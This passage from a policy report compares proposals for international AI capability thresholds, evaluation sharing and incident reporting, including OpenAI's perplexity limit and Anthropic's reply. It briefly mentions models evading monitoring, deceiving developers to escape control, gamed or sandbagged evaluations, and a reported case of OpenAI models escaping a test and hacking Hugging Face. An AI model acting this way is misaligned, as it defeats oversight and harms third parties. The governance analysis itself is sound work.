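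If negotiators wrote a benchmark into an agreement, they might have to replace it within a year. They could instead name an organisation to keep the tests up to date, as Scholefield and colleagues propose for the compute threshold in their treaty. That organisation would have to decide how much of the tests to publish, because developers can train their models on published questions, but other governments can't check the quality of secret ones.

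### OpenAI's proposal for a single measure

States could avoid some of these problems if one number tracked general ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as that number in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), where he argued that developers should use it to compare models and in shared safety standards. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in an essay on 30 November. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit.

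Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model has to predict four words in turn, and gives the words that actually come next probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%. Multiplied together, these come to 1/64. The perplexity is the inverse of their geometric mean:

perplexity = (1/64)^(−1/4) ≈ 2.8

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely words. A better model that gave each of the four words a probability of 50% would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is 1.04 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

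*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that log-perplexity on OpenAI's main test text fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the measure has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

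Pachocki wants developers to stay within common limits until they can understand and monitor their models better, and to agree on ways to check one another's safety claims. But he does not say where the first limit should be (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*), and neither do Altman and Brockman. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman also do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

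### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks.

Developers measure loss after pre-training, so it leaves out everything a model gains from later reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

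The scores come from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index places models and benchmarks on one scale, so evaluators can score a model that has taken only some of the tests. But the size of a point is arbitrary, and a ten-point gain at the top of the scale may not represent the same improvement as a ten-point gain lower down, which would complicate setting a limit in points.

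Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. In the example, training the better model to give one of the four words a probability of only 1% would raise its perplexity from 2 to 5.3. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity. Larsen and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, think auditors could detect obvious tricks by reading the training code and data, or by training the model further to bring out hidden abilities. They are less sure about changes that a developer might also make for legitimate reasons, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens.

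Kaplan also fears that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise tasks, and says there is evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Even an honestly reported perplexity score can mislead. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) includes a mathematical argument that the more accurate model does not always get the better score. Suppose one model answers 8 of 10 yes-or-no questions correctly, giving the correct answer a probability of 60% when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. Another answers 9 correctly, giving the correct answer a probability of 99% on those and 0.1% on the one it gets wrong. The second model is more accurate but has the worse perplexity, 2.0 against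 1.8, because the measure heavily penalises confident mistakes.

Pachocki acknowledges that companies' scores are hard to compare. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble one set of text for testing all frontier developers. This would be harder between the United States and China, since whether an American or a Chinese model scored better might depend on how much of the text was in Chinese.

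Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit as a first step, partly because developers could improve the standard later. But they warn that companies would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force. Like the unused chips that worry Forethought, these methods could cause very fast progress if someone leaked them or a company broke the agreement.

Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers that worry governments, but measuring them requires the kinds of evaluation that perplexity was supposed to make less important.

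### The network of government testers

Ten members work on common methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They changed the name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops "safety" and describes a more technical task. Members try to agree on how to measure a model, and each government decides what to do about the result.

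The members have also run tests together. In their first exercise, in November 2024, institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on general knowledge, made-up answers and use of several languages. A later exercise tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, with participants from other members including Australia, Canada and the EU, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The purpose was to develop shared ways of testing agents in different areas, which matters because evaluators have many more settings to choose when they test an agent than when they use a list of questions.

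In February 2026 the network set out eight points of agreement from the San Diego talks, which are described in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The network agreed that evaluators should decide what they want to find out before designing a test, and explain their methods so that others can repeat it. They should choose between measuring a model's best possible performance and its performance in expected use. They should also check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, and report how uncertain those results are.

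The other points are that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They should also consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work less well in some than in others.

Following these points would explain many differences between results. For example, ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra do not contradict each other once the reader knows which setup produced each one. But members left open some of the questions that matter most for a common threshold: whether evaluations should start from a theory of how an ability could lead to harm, which abilities to test first, and how to test a whole AI system instead of just the model. They also did not settle how much evaluators should reveal when a detailed account might help someone reproduce a dangerous ability.

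The American account of these talks is more guarded. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, calls the consensus preliminary and says that its AI centre, CAISI, will "advocate for U.S. interests" in further discussions. CAISI took public comments on its own draft guidance on automated benchmark tests until the end of March. In July the network published a joint guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Independent experts have been working towards the same goal. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that a group called Evals-Consensus issued guidance in June on how to build, maintain and report evaluations, after a public consultation and a structured survey of expert opinion.

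### China's position

China, the other leading AI power, does not belong to the network, so it is not committed to any of this. Chinese researchers want many of the same things, however. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a new report for the World Internet Conference led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), recommends that countries coordinate evaluations and produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". It also recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with capability thresholds that developers or regulators set in advance.

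Qiao and colleagues, who do not speak for the Chinese government, assessed how well 24 countries are prepared to govern frontier AI. Most had relatively strong institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and checking compliance.

China's official test requirements have concentrated on content rather than dangerous capability. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued basic security requirements for generative AI services. Providers have to test a model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, mostly to find out whether it produces prohibited, discriminatory or otherwise unlawful content. A model can pass many of these questions by refusing to answer, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation tests what the model could do if it didn't refuse. A foreign government would therefore learn very little about biological or cyber risks from a Chinese pass on the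 content test, and a Chinese content regulator would have little use for a Western capability score.

### Who gets to test the models

Evaluators can follow every recommended practice and still learn little if the developer gives them poor access. A June 2026 executive order in the United States provides for testing before release, but only with the developer's consent.

Companies made further voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, on 31 January 2027. An auditor could also confirm that a company follows its own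 procedures without measuring what its models can do.

Some evaluators now work inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to give outside evaluators access similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. These evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as how much AI research is done by AI. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

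OpenAI followed in November with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, shows how much such redactions can remove. The evaluators had extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Newsroom America, they found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk and say where they depended on missing evidence. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

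A foreign government reading the report could not examine the evidence, so it would have to trust METR. METR also says that much of what it saw could be interpreted in several ways, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different conclusion. Anthropic's reason for the redactions resembles a concern that Coe and Vaynman describe between states, since details that would convince an outsider could also help a competitor.

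### What would let one country accept another's results

Governments would first have to be sure they were discussing the same model. A developer may run several versions with different safeguards and tools, and may update them after a test. Evaluators could record a hash of the version they tested, and the developer would have to show that the model it released matched the hash.

Countries would also need enough detail about the test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators share enough for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results. For a dangerous capability, that would include the number of attempts, the tools, the time or money allowed for each task, the scoring method, and whether the model refused to cooperate. Governments could keep the most sensitive questions secret and publish everything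 else.

Institutes could compare their testing methods on a model that all of them can download. Suppose each gives the model 200 tasks of the same kind, and it scores 40% in one country and 52% in another. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the institutes would compare their settings and repeat the test until the results agreed. They would then have more reason to trust each other's results on a closed model that only one of them could examine.

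Under mutual acceptance, a pass in one country would count everywhere, which could encourage developers to choose the institute that puts the least effort into elicitation. *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations* proposes a joint body of developers and independent evaluators, and lists races to the bottom among the problems it would address. Governments could also reduce this risk by accepting one another's measurements but not their verdicts. Canada might use a Japanese score, for instance, but apply a stricter threshold. Governments could also agree that credible evidence of danger from any member would trigger further tests, and that a clean result from one would not prevent the others from testing again.

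These arrangements assume that governments want accurate results. Under a treaty with a capability threshold, a state would have a reason to test its own models badly, because a high score could force it to stop. Its rivals would want to run the tests themselves. They could use a secure facility where they can query the model without copying its weights. But the host would still learn which dangers they were testing for, and the rivals would learn what the host's best model could do.

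The United States and China could start by testing models that are already public. Chinese developers have released strong models such as DeepSeek-V3 for anyone to download, so American evaluators can test them without Beijing's permission and with the safeguards removed. Chinese evaluators can't do the same with GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 unless OpenAI or Anthropic agrees.

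## How far do national risk categories and thresholds agree?

Two governments could measure a model in the same way and still disagree about whether their rules apply to it. In its article on the Strategic Foresight Group's compact, GCSP argues that this problem is shrinking because the major powers now worry about the same four risks and set the threshold for extra scrutiny near 10^26 FLOP. The rules partly support this claim. They agree most on biological and chemical weapons, roughly on loss of control, and less on cyberattacks, and they disagree on manipulation.

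### The rules side by side

The United States has no federal law on frontier models, but California and New York have each passed a state law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In July they turned its frontier provisions into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

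For China, the table lists one framework from the standards committee TC260 and another by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Other trigger | Main duty | Force and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Above 10^25 FLOP | The Commission can designate smaller models | Evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks | Binding, enforceable since August 2026; the code is voluntary |
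| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million brings heavier duties | Publish and follow a safety framework | Binding, in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million brings heavier duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; file disclosures | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Framework Act and decree | About 10^26 FLOP | Capability and effect on society | Assess and reduce risks | Binding, in force since January 2026 |
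| US draft of June 2026 | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $50 million | Publish a safety report; large developers also need a framework and audits | Discussion draft |
| US FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue and AI spending bring heavier duties | Framework and yearly audit for large developers | Bill; no House floor vote by mid-September 2026 |
| TC260 framework | Top tier near 10^26 FLOP, according to GCSP | Graded risk | Follow guidance on managing risks | Guidance; version 3.0 appeared in September 2026 |
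| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia | None | Results of capability tests | Test for extreme risks before release | Voluntary |

The figure of 10^26 appears in most rows, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because some of the texts follow earlier ones. The Biden administration used the figure in an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. Belfield (2024) already called it an emerging standard in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. California then adopted it. New York's bill originally added a second test, that a model's computing had cost more than $100 million, but the final version follows California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the texts and shows that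 the June draft closely tracks the state laws.

Legislators copied one American threshold several times. This is useful because a company can do one calculation for several laws, but it doesn't show that regulators in different countries independently agreed on where danger begins. The EU chose its own threshold and set it ten times lower.

China is the hardest country to compare. GCSP described the TC260 threshold in July, before the committee published version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September. Version 2.0, from September 2025, refined the list of risks and introduced principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Qiao and colleagues, who cite version 3.0, define frontier AI by what it can do and set no compute threshold. Their definition also depends on the tools and permissions a system has, so a modest model with powerful tools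 could count as frontier AI but fall outside every American rule.

The penalties also differ greatly. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The June draft would treat each day as a separate violation, so a developer would have to break a rule for 600 days before its fines reached the EU figure. The two Chinese frameworks carry no fines.

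### One model under each rule

The example model from the section on counting compute took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train, and its total reached 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP after reinforcement learning. The table assumes the developer offers the model everywhere.

| Rule | At 6 × 10^25 FLOP | At 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies | Applies |
| California's SB 53 | Does not apply | Applies |
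| New York's RAISE Act | Does not apply | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea's law and decree | Does not apply | Applies if the model also meets the other tests |
| US June draft or FRONTIER Act, if enacted | Does not apply | Applies if the developer meets any revenue test |
| TC260 framework | Unclear | Probably in the top tier, on GCSP's account |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia | Depends on test results | Depends on test results |

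The model would pass the EU threshold about two weeks into its 87 days of pre-training. It would pass the American threshold only during reinforcement learning, which the American texts explicitly count. In California, the developer's duties could begin earlier, because the statute (as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack) covers anyone who has started training and "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. A developer that planned the reinforcement learning from the start would be covered from the first day of training. The two federal texts leave out those words, so it is less clear when a planned run begins to count under them.

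None of the American definitions specifies which operations in reinforcement learning count toward the total. Leaving out the compute used to generate the model's attempts would lower the total to 9 × 10^25, and the American rules would not apply. The Commission's guidelines address this question, but the answer matters less in the EU because the model is far above the threshold either way.

The rules can also differ in which company they cover. In the earlier example of two firms, Firm A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and Firm B adds 2.5 × 10^25. The EU's duties would normally fall on Firm A alone. The FRONTIER Act counts the original run together with later changes to "a preceding foundation model". Firm A's model would fall below the Act's threshold, but Firm B's version would reach 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP and exceed it, so the Act would cover only Firm B.

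A developer's finances matter too. Suppose the developer of the example model has $300 million in annual revenue and has spent $1.5 billion on AI over the past three years. In New York it would avoid the heaviest duties, which fall on large developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, puts the cutoff at $500 million in revenue. California and the June draft use the same cutoff. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, the company would count as large, because that bill's thresholds are more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. It would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. It would not need an assessment by a government-licensed body, which the bill requires only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion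 in AI spending.

The June draft would not cover a start-up with no revenue, however large its model. The July bill would cover it but impose only the lightest duties, even if it had raised $20 billion from investors. Revenue tests spare small companies paperwork, and American legislators were writing rules for companies. In an agreement between states, the same tests would leave a gap, because a military laboratory may have no revenue.

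### Do the powers agree on four risks?

GCSP's list consists of cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. Two documents match it closely. Developers who follow the EU's code of practice must assess cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Shanghai framework sets "red lines" that a model must not cross for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. The overlap between these two documents is the best evidence for GCSP's claim because they come from very different political systems.

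Biological and chemical weapons are the most widely agreed risk category. Every rule above that lists specific catastrophes includes biological weapons. South Korea's law doesn't mention them because it refers to risk in general and has no such list. GCSP also reports that in May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a planned protocol with China to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

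Even here the definitions leave room for dispute. Both federal texts count help with a weapon only if that help "is not publicly available". If a developer in another country releases a model that anyone can download and that gives dangerous advice, a later model that gives the same advice may add no risk in the legal sense. The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this by exempting publicly accessible information only when it is available from a source other than another foundation model (a general-purpose model of the same broad kind). The main definition still has the older wording.

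The American texts describe loss of control as a model "evading control" of its developer or user. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about loss of control and abuse of open-source models in version 2.0 of China's TC260 framework. Qiao and colleagues, however, consider crime, false information and failures in critical systems the most pressing problems, because these already do harm. They think the conditions that could trigger a catastrophic loss of control are still poorly understood, and they call for forward-looking assessment.

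The texts all mention cyberattacks, but they cover different kinds. The June draft counts a cyberattack only when the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention". An attack by a hacker who used a model as a tool and approved every step would fall outside this definition, however much damage it did. GCSP's evidence for the risk is this kind of misuse by hostile states, which it says already use frontier models to automate attacks. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to GCSP's meaning because it lists help with a "cyber weapon" alongside help with biological and nuclear weapons.

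Manipulation does not fit the claim, because no American definition of catastrophic risk includes it. The nearest offence on their lists is theft by false pretences, which would cover a large fraud but not an attempt to sway an election. Qiao and colleagues, by contrast, give false information its own category. One of their examples is a deepfake video from before Ireland's 2025 presidential election that falsely showed a candidate withdrawing. The June draft's section on free speech instead orders a study of how the government pressures AI companies over content. That makes American support for a common rule on manipulation unlikely.

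Some lists of extreme risks include automated AI research instead of manipulation. Amodei's proposal for American testing does this, and many companies' own policies also cover automated research. Countries using the two kinds of list could both report that they had tested for four extreme risks, though only three would be the same. Omitting automated research could matter a great deal to a treaty, since the MIRI draft aims to stop AI before it can automate research.

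The frameworks also sort risks by different criteria, which makes them harder to compare. The TC260 framework sorts risks by whether they arise from the technology itself, its use, or its wider effects. The American texts sort them by what the model does. Qiao and colleagues sort them by impact into five overlapping areas, so help with a biological weapon could count as either criminal misuse or catastrophic risk. They recommend working out how the categories in different frameworks correspond. This would be a modest and useful task for the network of government testers and its Chinese counterparts.

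### How much harm is severe?

The American texts all set the threshold for a catastrophe at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act require the harm to come from a single incident, but the June draft does not. If a model carried out 20 separate cyberattacks that each caused $100 million in damage, the $2 billion total would meet the June draft's threshold but not the others, unless a court treated the attacks as one incident.

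The July bill also excludes losses in a company's share value. An attack that destroyed $300 million of data and equipment and cut the victim's market value by $2 billion would count as $300 million of damage. The June draft defines property to include intangible property and has no such exclusion, so the same attack might qualify as a catastrophe. Obernolte and Trahan wrote both texts within two months of each other, and separate governments could differ this much too, even if they use the same words.

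The EU defines a systemic risk as one that could significantly affect the European market because of a model's reach, or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This can include harms that involve no deaths or property damage. Because the definition has no figures, it leaves more to the regulator's judgement, and a developer could find it harder to tell in advance whether a particular danger counts.

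Countries could also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has done enough when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, an expected loss of $5 billion, and should bring the United States $20 billion in benefits. American assessors could accept it, while a country that would suffer part of the damage and receive little of the benefit could use the same numbers and refuse. Aviation regulators set a limit that doesn't depend on benefits. In the United States, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

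### From Seoul to Paris

Governments have tried to set common thresholds before. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would define the point at which a model's severe risks became intolerable. If it could not keep the risks below that point, it would not develop or release the model. In a separate statement, which China did not sign, 27 countries and the EU said they aimed to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risks in time for the Paris summit.

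The companies delivered more than the governments did. Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic were among those that published frameworks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR compared twelve companies' policies and found a shared structure. A company names dangerous abilities, typically help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. It tests for them at intervals and commits to stronger security and safeguards, or to a halt, if a model has one.

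That structure is a reasonable model for a common capability threshold, but each company still sets its own thresholds, in its own words, and chooses the tests and judges the results. Two companies could both promise to stop at "dangerous" biological ability and stop at different points. The shared focus also has drawbacks. Participants in a session at the Paris summit warned against groupthink, and against applying one standard to both cybercrime, which is well documented, and autonomous AI, for which there is much less evidence.

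The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, ran an expert survey and a public consultation on thresholds, and held a session on them in Paris with UK AISI. Its account of the session, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describes a discussion among AI developers, EU officials and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. The participants did not produce a common threshold. Several doubted that AI thresholds could use probabilities as precise as aviation's, because frontier systems keep changing, have many uses and have little history of accidents to learn from. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators started discussing thresholds.

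The organisers ended the session with questions that a treaty would have to answer: how to count and evaluate each type of threshold, how to stop developers from gaming it, and what should happen when a model crosses one. They also stressed that any threshold involves a judgement about how safe is safe enough, which a precise-looking number can obscure. The governments had promised proposals but, judging by this session, had only reached an agenda for further research.

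### What a common threshold would need

The parties to a compact could agree on a minimum without adopting identical laws, leaving each government free to go further. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, for example, already covers every model that an agreed threshold of 10^26 would cover, provided both sides count compute in the same way. Several of the main laws are already close enough for such a minimum, which is the strongest point in GCSP's favour.

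The parties would still need a single definition of the models the agreement covers. It could not depend on revenue, because it would have to cover state laboratories as well as companies. If the agreement also named risks, the easiest list to start with would be biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The parties would then have to decide whether an attack under human direction counts. This list omits manipulation, which the EU and Chinese researchers care about, but they could continue to test for it at home.

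The parties would also need one counting rule. The American texts already count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but they would have to specify whether generating attempts counts and how to treat a model that passes through several firms. In the example, those two choices decided whether a rule applied.

Revising the thresholds may be the hardest part, because the existing laws give officials different powers. The FRONTIER Act would require a review of its thresholds at least every two years but would let American officials only raise them. It would also require them to consider more efficient algorithms, even though these would often be a reason to lower a threshold. If they raised the American threshold to 10^27 while the EU kept its own at 10^25, the gap would grow from tenfold to a hundredfold, and American law would no longer meet a common minimum of 10^26.

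The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses letting an agency issue a more specific definition and update it later. An international version would need an agreed body to propose changes, a fixed timetable, permission to raise or lower the threshold, and a rule for disagreements between states. The simplest rule would be to keep the old threshold until they agree. This would favour the states that preferred the old threshold, so the starting threshold would matter more.

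States would need a reason to accept this. Belfield proposed an international agency to harmonise and monitor national rules, with advanced chips available only to countries whose rules it had certified. China would have something to gain from this, but American legislators have been moving away from it. The June draft would have the United States form coalitions on AI standards with like-minded governments. It would exclude China unless the US Trade Representative certified that China was complying with World Trade Organization rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

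## What would shared incident reporting require?

States that can't agree on a threshold could still agree to warn one another when something goes wrong. The Strategic Foresight Group's compact includes common incident reports, and the United States and China promised each other a simple version in September 2026. Incident reporting doesn't require inspectors, but states would have to agree on which incidents to report, and so far the main rules differ on that.

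The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous and usually voluntary. Developers, researchers and governments tell one another about threats before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after a particular event, generally because a law requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it, often under time pressure and with incomplete facts.

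The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed in March 2025 to share information about flaws in models, threats such as attempts to steal them, and dangerous capabilities. A company may use what it learns only for safety and security. The forum says the arrangement has led to concrete improvements at member firms but gives no examples.

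The forum wants governments to keep the sharing of near misses between developers separate from compulsory reporting, because developers would share fewer of them if doing so meant having to file an official report. It also warns that a broad definition of an incident would bury the important reports, and that a short deadline would produce unreliable ones. These concerns are reasonable, but the forum's members would have to file the reports, so they also have an interest in narrow definitions and long deadlines.

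### A stolen model under four rules

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a large American developer discovers that somebody has copied the weights of its best model. Nobody has been hurt. The developer offers the model in California, New York and the EU, and has signed the EU's code of practice.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services: a theft of weights that results in death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers do not have to report a theft of weights that has not led to death or injury.

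New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that covered stolen model weights whenever the theft gave clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The final version follows California's narrower definition but sets a much shorter reporting deadline. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that covers incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

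The EU's AI Act also defines a serious incident by its harm: it must lead to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice goes further by setting a reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out of the company.

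| Rule | Must the developer report the theft alone? | First deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
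| EU AI Act | Probably not, until serious harm follows | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | Yes | 5 days after becoming aware | The same |

The EU's AI Office would therefore hear of the theft by 6 March, but officials in the developer's home state might hear nothing, because none of these rules requires the AI Office to tell them. A developer that had not signed the code (Meta declined to in 2025) could argue that it did not have to tell the AI Office either.

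Now suppose that the thieves use the model to attack a hospital on 20 March and a patient dies. The developer connects the attack to its model on 25 March. It would have to tell New York by 28 March and California by 9 April. The code allows ten days to report a death, so the EU would get a second report by 4 April. The report to New York would be the first that either American law required. It would come nearly four weeks after the developer discovered the theft, and only because the patient had died.

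The same gap appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's law did not cover the hack, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers that a mistake. The hack was probably not covered because nobody was injured. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

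### What a common report would have to settle

Negotiators would first have to decide whether to share reports only of events that have caused harm or also of events that could lead to harm. The OECD's 2024 definitions distinguish an AI incident, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, from an AI hazard, in which it could plausibly do so. On 1 March the stolen model would be a hazard. Other governments can do the most about it at that stage, so a shared system that covered only incidents would miss the most useful warning.

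A system that covered every hazard would produce too many reports, since models misbehave in small ways all the time. One solution is a short list of events that developers must report even if they caused no harm. Obvious entries would be the theft of a frontier model's weights and a model's escape from a test into someone else's computers. The Frontier Model Forum would leave near misses to voluntary sharing, but a theft is hardly a near miss, because the developer can't get the weights back.

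The OECD also has a common format for reports. Its February 2025 framework has 29 criteria, of which only a few are mandatory. They cover the date and nature of the event, the harm and who suffered it, the industry, the data, the model and the task it was performing. Countries could use the same form while keeping their own laws, and analysts could compare a Japanese report with a Canadian one. But the framework is voluntary and does not specify who must file a report, how soon, or to which authority. It also fits harm caused by a system in use better than it fits a theft, because the entries on victims and industry would be blank for a theft.

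Developers would normally file first, because they know most about their own models. But the victim of an attack, or the cloud company whose computers a runaway model is using, may notice the incident sooner. California's system accepts reports from the public as well as from developers. An international system would probably work best if each country had one office that collected these reports and decided which to pass on. Otherwise a developer might have to file in dozens of countries while still trying to stop the attack.

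Reporting deadlines vary widely. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a serious one, while California gives developers 15 days. The EU code already has a fairly simple answer to the Frontier Model Forum's complaint about hasty reports. The first report contains only what the developer knows at that point. The developer then updates it at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and files a final report, with an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

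The reporting periods also start at different events. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, and California's 15 days begin when it discovers one. A developer can delay both by investigating slowly. A common rule could avoid this by starting the period when the developer has good reason to suspect an incident, even if the suspicion later turns out to be wrong.

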